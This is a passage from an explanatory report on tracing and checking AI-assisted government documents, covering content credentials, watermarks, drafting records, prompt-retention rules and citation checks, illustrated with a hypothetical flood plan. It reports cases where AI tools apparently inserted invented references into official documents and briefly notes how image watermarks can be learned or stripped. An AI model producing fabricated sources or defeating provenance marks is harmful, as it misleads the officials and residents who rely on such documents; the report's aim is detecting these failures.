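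There is no central database, so a checker has to know where to look. C2PA also recommends making it optional to store credentials this way, partly for privacy. If the council removes a landowner's name from the published credential but an earlier version is still in the database, a stranger could use the watermark to find the name.

### Watermarks that identify AI pictures

An AI provider can also use a watermark just to show that a picture is AI-generated, without a database. This works better for pictures than for text, because a picture has many more small details that software can change without anybody noticing.

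Many image generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. A method called Tree-Ring alters the starting noise so that a mathematical transformation of it contains rings of zeros. To test a picture, the detector runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then checks whether the values in the rings are unusually small. The mark resists some attacks, but Fritz reports that it lowers image quality and variety, and that an attacker's neural network can easily learn the pattern.

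Fritz finds that no image watermark is clearly the best. Researchers have no common benchmark, most of the work is academic, and there is little experience of attacks in real use. Google reports that its image version of SynthID withstands resizing, cropping and re-encoding, but hasn't released enough detail for him to assess it. He suggests measuring detection and false-positive rates after standard changes, such as JPEG compression at quality levels 75 and 50 or cropping to the central 80%. A tougher test is to have a second AI model redraw the picture, and he doubts that any watermark can fully withstand this.

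He advises providers to use both methods where feasible. If the consultant takes a screenshot of the rendering, the credential is lost, but a good watermark will probably remain. An inspector could then tell from the watermark that AI made the picture, but not what the consultant changed afterwards.

If a picture is unmarked, the only way to check whether AI made it is to use a detector that looks for typical traces of AI generation. Fritz puts the accuracy of these detectors at 80% to 99% under controlled conditions, when the test pictures resemble the training data, and expects it to drop with new generators. These figures come from general research, not from tests on architectural renderings, many of which were computer-generated long before generative AI.

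### PDFs and Word files

Many councils already sign PDFs electronically, and these signatures and content credentials can interfere with each other. Under version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, the software adding the credential has to know in advance that a PDF signature will follow, so that it can reserve space for it. The PDF signature then covers the whole file, including the credential. If Saltmere's legal department instead certifies the plan first and locks it against changes, nobody can add a credential later without violating the lock. In Word files, by contrast, Word's own signature has to come first.

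A PDF program can save changes by adding them to the end of the file. The standard allows each new version to have its own credential, and a checker has to read them all. But if a clerk adds page numbers with a program that doesn't support credentials, the hash no longer matches, and the checker gets the same warning as if somebody had changed the number of flooded homes from 412 to 1,140.

At least some tools don't support everything the specification allows. An older release of *c2patool*, the main open-source program for handling credentials, could read them in PDFs but not write them, and its list of supported formats didn't include Word files. A council should therefore ask its software supplier whether the product can write credentials into a PDF, since "C2PA" support may cover only photographs.

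### Map layers

The flood map in the PDF is a picture, but the data behind it is usually a layer in a geographic information system (GIS), the mapping software planners use. A layer might contain the water depth at every point in the town. GIS isn't in the format list in version 2.2 of the specification, but some map formats are built on general formats that are.

| Map format | What it is | Where a credential could go |
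|---|---|---|
| GeoTIFF | A grid of values, such as water depths, stored as a TIFF image | Inside the file |
| KMZ | Map shapes in a ZIP archive | Inside the file |
| Shapefile | Several files that belong together, such as outlines, a data table and the map projection | In a separate file with a hash for each part |
| GeoPackage | A database that can hold many layers | In a separate file |
| GeoJSON | Map shapes written as text | In a separate file, because the format has no room for comments |

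The standard allows these options, but GIS programs may not offer them. A program that doesn't support credentials would probably drop them when a planner converts a layer to another projection. A credential stored in a separate file can also get lost when somebody emails only the map.

A shapefile has an additional weakness because it is a collection of files. C2PA notes that a credential for a collection doesn't have to list every file, which lets an attacker add files without breaking the signature. If the signer left out the file that defines the map projection, somebody could supply a different one and shift the flood zone by a street, and the signature would still be valid.

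Credentials could be very useful for maps if GIS programs supported them. The flood layer's credential could name the terrain model and the river survey as inputs, each with its own hash, so an engineer could confirm which version of the survey the consultant used. That would make errors in the map easier to find, although the credential wouldn't show whether the water depths were right.

Watermarks are a poor substitute for signed metadata in map layers. Small pixel changes do no harm in a rendering, but watermarking a map layer means slightly altering the data itself, such as water depths or boundaries. A homeowner whose house is just outside the flood zone could reasonably object to that.

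Many residents will see the layer only through an interactive map on the council's website, which draws a new picture whenever they zoom in. A credential on the layer doesn't automatically carry over to those pictures, so the website would have to sign each one or link to the signed data.

### Plain text and web pages

Plain text has no metadata, and for a long time Content Credentials didn't cover it. Version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, added a way to embed them in text, and version 2.4 has three. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the work of a company that helped write this part of the standard, explains how they work:

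- Software can turn the credential into invisible characters and add them to the end of the text.
- It can put a visible block with the credential, or a link to it, in a comment or at the top of a structured file.
- On a web page, it can place the credential or a link in the page's code, where visitors don't normally see it.

The invisible characters differ from a text watermark, which consists of the model's choice of words. Each of the 256 invisible characters represents one possible value of a byte, so a 10-kilobyte credential would add about 10,000 characters to a resident's short letter.

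Encypher says the characters survive copying and pasting. But they are at the end of the text, so a journalist who copies one paragraph from page 12 won't copy them. If she copies the whole text and corrects one typo, the hash no longer matches. An officer who pastes two signed letters into one file also creates an error, because a text may contain only one credential. Anyone who knows the characters are there can easily delete them.

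A text credential is therefore better suited to official wording that nobody should change. Saltmere could sign the final text of its flood regulations, and a builder could check that his copy exactly matches the version the council adopted. The council would learn little from credentials about whether AI wrote a resident's letter, since most people type letters in programs that don't add credentials.

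### China's metadata fields

China's national standard GB 45438-2025 specifies the hidden labels that the country's labelling measures require. The label is a short piece of text under the heading "AIGC", with these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be, 3 if the platform suspects it |
| ContentProducer | The name or code of the service that generated the content |
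| ProduceID | That service's reference number for the item |
| ContentPropagator | The name or code of the platform that distributes the content |
| PropagateID | The platform's reference number for the item |
| ReservedCode1 and ReservedCode2 | Space for the service's and the platform's own security data, such as a check that the content is unchanged |

If a Chinese city posted an AI rendering of a new flood wall, the file's metadata would contain a 1 to mark it as AI-generated, the name of the image service and a reference number. The platform would add its own name and number, and an investigator could take both numbers to the companies that issued them. The metadata would therefore show how the picture reached the public, which a Content Credential may not. But it has no field for edit history, so it wouldn't record that someone had painted over an embankment.

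The reserved fields leave room for a signature, but the basic label works without one. That makes it cheap for a small company to add, but also easy for anybody to change. Fritz warns that with unsigned metadata, someone could label a genuine picture as AI-generated to discredit it. A developer who wants to build on Saltmere's lowest street could do this to a scanned photograph of the 1987 flood. The Chinese measures forbid forging or maliciously deleting labels, but a checker who sees only the file can't tell whether anybody has done so.

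## Records of how a document was drafted

A drafting record is a log that an organisation keeps while it works on a document. For the Saltmere plan, it would cover details such as who told the model to consider only a higher embankment, which edition of the flood survey the consultant gave it, and who approved page 12. Labels, watermarks and signed metadata can show that a model helped to produce the plan, but they usually can't show these details, and the people involved may not remember them two years later at a hearing.

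| Entry in the record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Model, version and settings | Does the error come from a version with known faults? |
| Prompt | What did the consultant ask for, and what did she rule out? |
| Sources given to the model, with dates | Did the model have the flood survey, and which edition? |
| Raw output | Which words and numbers did the model write? |
| Human edits | Who changed them, and why? |
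| Reviewer and sign-off | Who approved the text, and what did they check? |

In *Protocol as Prescription*, Startari (2025) designed a drafting record for health ministries that links every clause of a published policy to the prompts, sources and reviewers behind it. The ministry saves a snapshot when it sets the objectives, after drafting, after legal review and at publication, so an auditor can see which of the model's phrases remained.

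Software also flags wording that could change somebody's duties, and a person has to accept, change or reject each flagged passage. The model might write "may" where an earlier draft had "must", or write "the flood doors will be inspected every year", which leaves open whose job that is. Startari demonstrated the method only on a simulated ministry, so how much work it would create in a real one is unclear.

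### Connecting the entries

A list of entries in date order is hard to use when a plan has dozens of sources and drafts. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a standard for describing a document's history as a network instead. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains its three building blocks. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset, a chart or one version of a chapter. An activity is something that creates or changes entities, such as editing or translating. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity.

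Standard relations connect entities, activities and agents. An activity "used" one entity, and another entity "was generated by" the activity. The activity "was associated with" an agent, who may have "acted on behalf of" another agent. One entity can also be "derived from" another, for instance as a quotation or a revision.

In the primer's example, a blogger called Betty suspects a mistake in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She follows the relations back from the article to the chart, from the chart to a table that groups the figures by region, and from there to the government's dataset. She also learns that Derek made both the table and the chart, and finds out which company he worked for. She then knows where to look for the mistake and whom to ask.

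PROV is older than today's language models, but Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extended it to cover them in *PROV-AGENT*. They treat each call to a model as an activity that uses a prompt and a particular model and generates a response. Their software automatically records the prompt, response and settings whenever a program calls the model. They tried it on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a model decides how to print each layer and one bad decision can affect all the layers above. Similarly, a wrong water level in chapter 1 of a flood plan can end up in the map, the cost estimate and the summary.

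A record can follow the PROV standard without naming a person, because the standard allows a program to be an agent. A council that wants to know who is answerable for a document has to require a person's name at each approval.

### The history of one sentence

The table shows the drafting record for this sentence from the Saltmere plan: "The sea at Saltmere will probably be 25 to 56 cm higher in 2080 than it is today, with a central estimate of 38 cm, so this plan raises the embankment by 60 cm." All the figures and sources are invented.

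| Step | What the record contains | How PROV describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | National sea-level projections, 2024 edition, page 83, downloaded on 4 May 2026: a rise of 44 cm by 2080, likely range 31 to 62 cm, compared with the average for 1995–2014 | An entity |
| Model call | The prompt "Write a sentence on sea level for general readers", the model's version and settings, and the time | An activity that used the source and the prompt, associated with the consultant |
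| Raw output | "By 2080, the sea at Saltmere will be 44 cm higher than it is today." | An entity generated by the model call and derived from the source |
| Edit | The consultant subtracts the 6 cm that the sea has already risen, according to the harbour's tide gauge, and writes 38 cm | An activity that used the raw output and the gauge data, and generated a revision |
| Review | The town's engineer adds the range and the decision on the embankment, then approves the sentence | An activity associated with the engineer, who acted on behalf of the council |

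A resident who looks up page 83 will find 44 cm, not 38, and may think the council has understated the danger. The record explains the difference and shows that the model mistakenly compared 2080 with today, whereas the source compares it with an earlier period. If the consultant had missed this, an inspector could have found it by checking the raw output against the source.

The engineer chose the 60 cm figure, which doesn't appear in any source, because it covers the top of the likely range with 4 cm to spare. Someone who lives behind the embankment may well think 4 cm is too little, and can see from the record which decision to challenge and who made it.

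### Linking facts to passages

Regulators in toxicology rely on figures from hundreds of studies. *Evidence-based AI* (Luechtefeld and Hartung, 2026) proposes that AI systems reviewing evidence must link every extracted fact, and above all every number, to the exact passage it comes from. The system must label anything it has interpreted or worked out as "inference". If a source doesn't give a value, the system must write "not reported" rather than guess. If two sources disagree, it must show both.

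Under this rule, the 44 cm, the range of 31 to 62 cm and the 6 cm from the tide gauge are extracted facts, and each needs a link. The 38 cm and the range of 25 to 56 cm are inferences, so the record must show the subtraction. The 60 cm is a decision. A link to "National sea-level projections, 2024" would not be enough, because a reader might have to search 300 pages for the number.

The rule would have caught the false figure of 1,140 flooded homes on page 12 if the model had made it up, because the figure would have had no passage to link to. But Luechtefeld and Hartung's checklist accepts a system in which 95% to 100% of the extracted numbers have links. If the Saltmere plan contains 300 such numbers, 15 could lack links at the lower limit, including the 1,140. Luechtefeld and Hartung allow looser thresholds for exploratory work and want strict ones for regulatory decisions. A flood plan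 has only a few hundred numbers and affects people's homes, so it could reasonably aim for 100%.

A link shows where a statement came from, but the source may not support the statement. For example, the model took its sentence about 44 cm from page 83 but misstated what was there. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what AI systems do, treats the difference between influencing an output and justifying it as fundamental. It therefore uses separate relations for "supports" and "contradicts". Someone still has to compare the passage with the sentence before choosing between them.

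### What officials have to record

Governments ask their staff for much less than this. Australia's Department of Finance requires staff to disclose AI use that significantly influences decisions on policy, advice or operations, or when no subject-matter expert has checked the content, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*. They don't have to disclose routine drafting that a staff member reviews and approves. Under these rules, staff might not have to disclose using AI to draft a history of Saltmere's floods, but they would have to disclose it if AI significantly influenced the choice between building an embankment and moving a street.

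*Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing* (DeLaCerda, 2024) proposes that US Air Force authors disclose their use of AI, cite each generated passage and certify that "a human" has verified it. DeLaCerda, an Air Force lawyer, chose "a human" over "the author" because the officer who signs a document often did not research it. That is realistic, but the reader does not learn who did the checking.

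According to Stellenbosch University's Policy Innovation Lab, South Africa had to withdraw its draft national AI policy because the reference list included fictitious sources. The lab then held a webinar with the Presidency on how officials should use language models. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) came out of this work. CRAFT stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Under these principles, officials should check a model's output against the original sources, and a specific person should answer for each decision to which the model contributed. Officials should also disclose more as the model's role moves from improving the language to contributing substance.

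Fourie and colleagues disclose that a language model helped them collect and synthesise sources, criticised parts of the text, drafted the summary table and helped with the final editing. They write that they verified all factual claims and sources. This disclosure is more informative than "drafted with AI", but it doesn't name the model or explain who checked which claim, so a reader who found an error couldn't trace it. Proportionate disclosure gives readers a summary, but an investigator would still need the drafting record.

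### A public register of tools

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) requires central government to publish information about the algorithmic tools it uses. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. By the end of 2025, departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. Enforcement is fairly lenient. A department that seeks approval for certain digital spending has to explain how it will comply, but the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) says that answering "no" won't lead to automatic rejection.

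The standard would reveal little about the Saltmere plan. It is only a recommendation for town councils, and even a ministry would publish one record per tool, not one per document. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) lists a tool that summarises consultation responses for decision-makers as in scope. Residents could therefore learn that a ministry uses such a tool and how it works, but not what it did with their letters. The policy generally excludes models that predict flood risk, because they don't decide about individuals, and a civil servant's ad hoc use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings. Drafting a chapter with a general chatbot would probably fall outside the standard as well.

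### Keeping and releasing prompts

Archives have started to decide which prompts governments must keep. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, updated in September 2026, tells agencies to keep AI output that contributes substantially to an important document or that officials rely on for a decision, along with any prompts needed to understand it. Agencies can generally delete chat logs once staff have had time to save what matters elsewhere. If an agency accepts AI text as final without checking it, it should record in the file's metadata that the content is AI-generated and unconfirmed.

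The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) is more permissive. Under NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued in August 2026, using AI does not in itself create a federal record. A prompt probably becomes one if an agency saves it in its own system and either circulates it or uses it for official purposes. Text that stays in a ChatGPT account isn't necessarily a record. Agencies may also destroy an "intermediary" record as soon as they have created the document it was for. A federal flood agency could therefore lawfully delete its prompts before anybody questions the plan.

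Local rules can be stricter. King County, Washington, treats both prompts and results as public records if they concern county business. If Kingsland had followed the federal approach, it might have had much less of its manager's chat history to hand over.

Judging a prompt's importance by how routine it looks is also risky. State Records of South Australia's *Artificial intelligence and information management* lists prompts that officials needn't keep, including requests to check spelling or reword a paragraph, and searches for relevant policies in other jurisdictions. If Saltmere's consultant asked how other towns deal with floods and the answer mentioned only embankments, readers would learn more about the plan from that search than from any later prompt.

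In the UK, prompts are subject to freedom of information law if a public authority still holds them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the law, and its May 2026 guidance, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, requires authorities to search the AI tool itself when a request covers conversations stored there. Under the guidance, authorities should also move official information from the tool to a proper records system. They can't withhold AI output just because it is inaccurate.

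How much this helps depends on how long the prompts are kept. The ICO itself uses Copilot for tasks that include analysing consultation responses, and deletes all prompts and Copilot outputs after seven days, according to the ICO's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. If Saltmere did the same, a resident who read the published plan and asked for the prompts a month later would get only those that someone had saved elsewhere before they were deleted. Saltmere's prompts may also be in the consultant's account rather than the council's. The National Archives of Australia recommends that the contract specify who owns such data and how long the supplier must keep it.

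### Why a prompt can't replace the output

Keeping only the prompt doesn't reliably show what the model wrote, because running it again may produce different text. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. At a temperature of 0, the model should always pick the most likely token and write the same text every time, but in practice it may not. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at this setting. For GPT-4o mini, the number of different texts was about 24% of the number of runs, and for a small Llama model it was about 9%. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. Both models are old and small, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

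*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes several reasons why the same prompt can produce different text. Providers process many users' prompts together, and the grouping can slightly change the model's calculations. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny change can affect which one the model picks, and that changes the rest of the text. New hardware or software can have the same effect. A provider may also replace the model without changing its name. Specially written software can make the output identical every time, but a council that uses a commercial chatbot can't install it.

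An inspector who reruns a consultant's 2026 prompt in 2028 may get a different figure or no figure at all, so the new output can't prove what the model originally wrote. The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommend that researchers record the model's version, settings and date, and archive the raw output. This advice also suits planning offices.

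Even a perfect rerun would not show that the text was right. The US Department of the Interior (2026) warns its staff that more consistent output isn't necessarily more reliable. A model could write 1,140 flooded homes a hundred times in a row and still be wrong. A reader would have to check the figure against the flood survey.

### Cost, confidentiality and unread logs

Software can capture prompts and outputs automatically, and storing them costs little. The work that needs judgement takes the most time, such as linking each number to its source passage and explaining edits. At three minutes per number, 300 numbers would take 15 hours, or about two working days. That seems reasonable for an embankment plan but not for a leaflet about the opening ceremony. Some of this work would also replace checks a careful reviewer has to do anyway.

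The National Archives of Australia warns that keeping too much makes important records harder to find, slows down freedom of information requests and leaves sensitive material exposed for longer. Saltmere's prompts might include 230 residents' comments with names and addresses. The council could limit the risk by recording only each comment's reference number and keeping the originals in its existing files. It could also keep the full record internally and publish a shorter version. The UK government's ATRS similarly lets departments describe sensitive data in general terms.

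Officials who know that strangers may read their prompts could become more careful, but they could also switch to a private account that the council can't search. Australia's Department of Finance bans staff from entering personal or classified information into public tools such as ChatGPT, and offers them an internal version of Copilot for sensitive work. An approved tool that is good enough to use probably keeps records more complete than a ban alone.

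The most serious objection is that nobody will read the logs. Kingsland's council passed the ordinance even though the chat history existed. Luechtefeld and Hartung would make record-keeping part of drafting, so that a document can't move to the next stage until it has the required entries. A number without a source would then hold up the Saltmere plan even if no councillor opened the log. A hurried consultant could get past this by linking the number to any page, so somebody has to test a sample of the links. If 15 of the 300 numbers have bad links, an inspector who checks 20 at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one. Checking 20 might take an hour if the links point to exact passages.

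The council also writes its own record and could alter it after a flood. Few of the systems that Wang, Zhang and colleagues reviewed are reported to protect against this. A simple precaution is to calculate a hash of the record at sign-off and print the hash in the published plan, so that any later change is detectable. The hash can't reveal what was never recorded, such as a question the consultant asked a chatbot on her own phone.

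## Checking claims, citations and calculations

Even with a complete drafting record, somebody still has to check that the Saltmere plan is right. Several governments have published documents that nobody had checked closely enough. Most of the errors discovered were references to works that don't exist, probably because those are the easiest errors for an outsider to prove.

### Official documents with invented sources

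South Africa's draft national AI policy went through internal review and Cabinet before the government published it for comment on 10 April 2026. The 86-page draft had 67 references. According to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, an organisation called Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems in the draft on 24 April, and the news site News24 reported the next day that at least six of its sources were fictitious. Some of the cited journals don't exist, and others never published the cited articles, according to Stuff. Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that he called unverified AI citations the "most plausible explanation".

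A month later, the department still wasn't sure how the fake references had got in. Two suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document without telling anyone. But the department's director-general told parliament that the references came from a Chilean document, which officials had translated from Spanish as background material. She did not confirm that the Chilean document contained the fakes. So it isn't established that ChatGPT invented them. If the Chilean explanation is right, even declaring the use of AI might not have helped, because the officials would have copied the fakes from a document they trusted. The new draft is not due before March 2027 (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*), at least eleven months after the first one.

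In the United States, false citations helped defeat a policy in court, at least for now. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had changed its rules for teen pregnancy prevention grants, and its calls for applications cited seven articles. Two counties and several health and education groups sued. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, argued in the plaintiffs' brief that two of the articles were made up and that three others had never appeared in the journals HHS named. The researchers credited with those three had published articles with similar titles elsewhere, but the brief argues that these don't support the policy either. HHS cited one of them on adolescents' decisions, but it is about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners.

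*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS from implementing the policy while the case continues. In the accompanying opinion, quoted by HealthDay (2026), the judge called the changes "likely arbitrary and capricious" and described such references as "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He and the plaintiffs inferred the use of AI from the errors. The inference is reasonable, but the plaintiffs' argument doesn't depend on it, because a study that doesn't exist can't justify a policy, whether a person or an AI invented it. However, according to K-12 Dive, the judge did not order HHS to reinstate the grants, nearly all of which it had terminated.

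A false source can look precise. Deloitte Australia wrote a 237-page report on welfare enforcement for the Australian employment department (DEWR). In correspondence that DEWR released, a journalist points out that the report quoted "Justice Davis" at paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court case. The judge's name is Davies, and the quotation appears nowhere in the orders she issued. Newsday (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, had alerted the media to the errors, and that Deloitte agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee. According to Rest of World, Deloitte confirmed in an email to the government that generative AI had caused errors in the citations.

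Fortune (2025) reports that Deloitte corrected the report and wrote that the changes did not affect its findings or recommendations. That may be true, since a conclusion can be right even if a source cited for it is false. But if the findings stayed the same when some of the sources were removed, they must have been based on something else, which readers need to know to check them.

The Norwegian city of Tromsø is the closest parallel to Saltmere. According to PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune*, the city's chief executive sent out a plan to reorganise its schools and kindergartens for consultation on 18 February 2025, together with a paper on the evidence behind it. The AI Incident Database records that the evidence paper cited works that don't exist, including a book attributed to Thomas Nordahl, a real professor. An account published by SKUP (2026), a Norwegian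 association for investigative journalism, describes how three education researchers at the local university investigated the sources and gave their findings to two newspapers. According to Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø*, the chief executive admitted that staff had used AI, the city halted the consultation, and the director responsible for education gave up her post.

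One of the newspapers, iTromsø (2026), then fought for the chat logs and won a decision that Norway's public records law covers them. The several hundred pages it received showed that the city had little control over how staff used ChatGPT. The newspaper also built an AI detector, which suggested that central parts of the city's paper were generic AI text without local analysis. A lack of local analysis would be a worse fault in a school plan than a false footnote, but it is much harder to prove.

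Rest of World describes three more cases. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from the Stanford centre CISAC, adds details on one of them, which involves the European cybersecurity agency ENISA. Legalbrief describes the errors in a fourth case, at South Africa's Department of Home Affairs, and iAfrica describes the response.

| Document | What was false | Who exposed it | What followed | AI use |
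|---|---|---|---|---|
| South African white paper on citizenship and immigration | Dead links, and real titles with the wrong authors and dates | News24 | The department withdrew the reference list and appointed two law firms | Suspected |
| White House report on children's health | Studies that don't exist, and wrong conclusions from real ones | The Washington Post, among others | The White House spoke of "formatting issues" and uploaded a corrected version | Suspected, because some links contained a marker typical of ChatGPT |
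| Deloitte's health care report for Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada | Fake citations | The Independent, a local news outlet | Deloitte corrected the citations, and the province changed its tender documents | Reported |
| ENISA's threat reports | 26 of 492 footnotes in one report | Researchers at a German university | The agency issued a revision that corrected some links | Admitted |

### Five checks

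A careful reader could have found these false references without any special technique. The full procedure for a plan has five steps:

1. Split the text into claims, each of which is a single statement that can be true or false.
2. Confirm that every cited source exists, with the stated author, title, year and place of publication.
3. Open the source and confirm that it supports the claim.
4. Confirm that the laws and data are current.
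5. Recompute the figures.

Suppose the Saltmere plan contains this paragraph: "The 1987 flood damaged 1,140 homes. Raising the embankment will cost €9.2 million, or about €8,100 for each of these homes, and will meet the legal requirement to withstand a once-in-a-century flood. Flood walls also raise house prices by 12% (Marsh, 2021)." The three sentences contain six claims. The table uses invented details to show what a checker might find.

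| Claim | What the checker does | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| The flood damaged 1,140 homes | Opens the 1987 flood survey | The survey gives 412 |
| The embankment will cost €9.2 million | Opens the engineer's estimate | The figure is right, but in 2021 prices |
| This is about €8,100 per home | Repeats the division | The division is right, but with 412 homes the result is about €22,300 |
| The law requires protection against a once-in-a-century flood | Reads the version now in force | Since 2025, the law has required protection against a once-in-200-years flood |
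| The embankment will meet the legal requirement | Compares the design with the engineer's flood model | It meets the old requirement but not the new one |
| Flood walls raise house prices by 12% | Looks for the article by Marsh | The journal exists, but the article doesn't |

Splitting the text matters because the second sentence combines four of the claims. A reviewer who knows that the cost is right could easily approve the whole sentence and miss the outdated law. The false number of homes also makes the embankment's value for money look almost three times as high as it is. The checker therefore has to correct the inputs before recomputing anything, then look for every other place the plan uses the old result, such as the summary and the captions.

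The outdated law matters more than the invented article about house prices because it could stop the project. The article would embarrass the council most, but removing it wouldn't change the plan. Press coverage of AI errors concentrates on invented sources, so it is a poor guide to where a checker should spend her time.

For the second step, she has to compare every part of the reference. Some references in South Africa's white paper gave real titles with the wrong authors and dates, so searching for the title alone would not have exposed them. A working link isn't enough either, because it may lead to something else. The Washington Post found at least 21 dead links among the 522 footnotes in the White House report, but some of those pages could have moved, so a dead link doesn't prove that the source is fake.

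The third step is slower. The checker has to find the relevant passage, which is quick if the drafting record links each claim to one, and then decide whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or is about something else. HHS's citations of real articles would have failed this step even if the department had named the right journals. One article reviewed fertility-tracking methods of family planning, but HHS used it to claim that girls who learn "body literacy" are more likely to stay abstinent.

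Step four would have caught the zoning district in Kingsland's ordinance, because comparing the draft with the city's zoning code would have shown that the code had no such district. Language models are prone to this kind of error because they learn from many cities' rules and from several years' versions of each. Human planners also make it when they copy from an old plan.

Claims without a reference also need checking. The fifth claim in the table has no source to look up, because it is a conclusion drawn from the design and the law. A checker who works only through the reference list would miss it.

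### Which checks software does well

Software is most useful for confirming that academic sources exist. Most recent journal articles have a DOI, a permanent number listed in a public register. A program can look up the DOI and compare the registered author, title, year and journal with those in the plan. This takes seconds for sixty references and needs no AI. It would probably have caught the two articles that HHS seems to have invented and the three it attributed to the wrong journals, provided the program required an exact match. A program that allowed approximate matches might have accepted similar titles by the same authors without warning.

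Planning documents cite many sources that aren't in any such register. Saltmere's flood survey exists only on paper in the town hall, so a program would report it as missing, just as it would an invented source. A person has to follow up every source the software can't find, which may be half the list for a local plan.

Ordinary software can also recompute figures, as long as somebody has entered the right formula. A spreadsheet will divide €9.2 million by 1,140 correctly every time, but it won't detect an error in the number of homes. A program can fetch the current text of a law from an official database, but it may take a lawyer to decide whether that version applies to a plan the council began two years ago.

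Checking whether a source supports a claim requires reading, which a language model can help with. A program gives the model the claim and the passage and prompts it to judge whether the passage supports the claim. It is hard to say how often today's models judge this correctly for planning documents. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) reviewed research up to July 2026 and included only five studies that measured anything, none of which was mainly a test of citation checking.

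The closest result in their review comes from education, where several copies of GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, worked together to judge whether AI-written study advice was reliable and were 93.1% accurate. The study also found four types of bias in models that act as judges. A current model would probably do better, but the older figure still helps show how an imperfect checker can be useful.

Suppose the Saltmere plan makes 300 claims, 15 of which are false, and the checking model correctly classifies 93.1% of the true claims and 93.1% of the false ones. It flags 14 of the false claims and about 20 of the true ones. The human checker then has 34 claims to look at closely instead of 300, and finds nearly all the errors. If the council relied on the model alone, it would delete about 20 correct statements and keep one false one. The calculation assumes that the checking model's mistakes are unrelated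 to the drafting model's. They may not be, particularly if the same model did both jobs, because whatever caused an error in the draft could also cause the model to miss it.

AI research tools are designed to prevent errors earlier, by searching for relevant documents and giving the passages to the model before it writes. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. In one test that Heydari and Alavi describe, with 150 urology questions, a model with retrieval gave a better answer than the basic model 88.5% of the time. The model with retrieval also declined to answer when the researchers asked about an invented disease. A small model with retrieval outperformed a much larger one without it. However, the 88.5% figure only compares pairs of answers, and the better answer in a pair can still be wrong.

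A model can also have the right source and use it incorrectly. Another study in the review attributed more than 64% of medical hallucinations to faulty reasoning and fewer to gaps in knowledge. The model's sea-level sentence for Saltmere contained this kind of error.

Invented references have become rare in the output of the best models, as Xexéo found for ChatGPT, yet reports of them in court cases have multiplied. According to Fortune (2026), one project that tracks these cases went from finding two or three a month to around five a day in about a year. More people now use AI, many of them with weaker models, and more people look for the errors. As models improve further, a larger share of the remaining errors will probably be citations of real sources that don't support the claim, and a register of publications can't detect those.

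### How many references and claims to check

A busy official may want to check only a few references and trust the rest. Suppose 6 of the 60 references in a plan are invented, a similar share to the South African draft, and she picks 10 at random. The first one she picks is genuine with a probability of 54/60. If it is, 53 of the remaining 59 are genuine, and so on. The chance that all ten are genuine is

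(54/60) × (53/59) × … × (45/51) ≈ 0.32

So she has a 32% chance of missing every fake reference in a list where one in ten is fake. The table gives this chance for other numbers.

| References checked, out of 60 | 6 are invented | 2 are invented | 1 is invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 69% | 83% |
| 20 | 8% | 44% | 67% |
| 30 | 1% | 25% | 50% |
| 60 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The right-hand columns are closer to the usual case. Fortune describes a collection of research papers with fabricated citations. The vast majority of the papers had only one or two fakes among several dozen references. Checking half the list would miss a single fake half the time. In the ENISA report, where 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong, a sample of ten footnotes would have missed every error about 58% of the time.

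The council should confirm that every reference exists. Checking 60 references at two minutes each takes two hours, or much less if software handles the academic ones. One fake reference is enough to discredit a plan, because opponents will reasonably ask what else nobody checked.

Sampling makes more sense for large sets of claims, when the council wants to know roughly how reliable a document is. Suppose the plan and its technical annexes contain 2,000 claims, and a checker tests 60 of them at random without finding an error. If 5% of the claims were false, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or 4.6%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. When a sample contains no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, so she would need about 300 checks without an error to lower it to 1%.

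An error rate just under 5% could still mean nearly 100 false claims. If she finds one error among the 60, the upper limit rises to about 8%, and she should correct the error and ask how it arose. For example, if the consultant took one rainfall figure from an outdated dataset, every other figure from that dataset needs checking.

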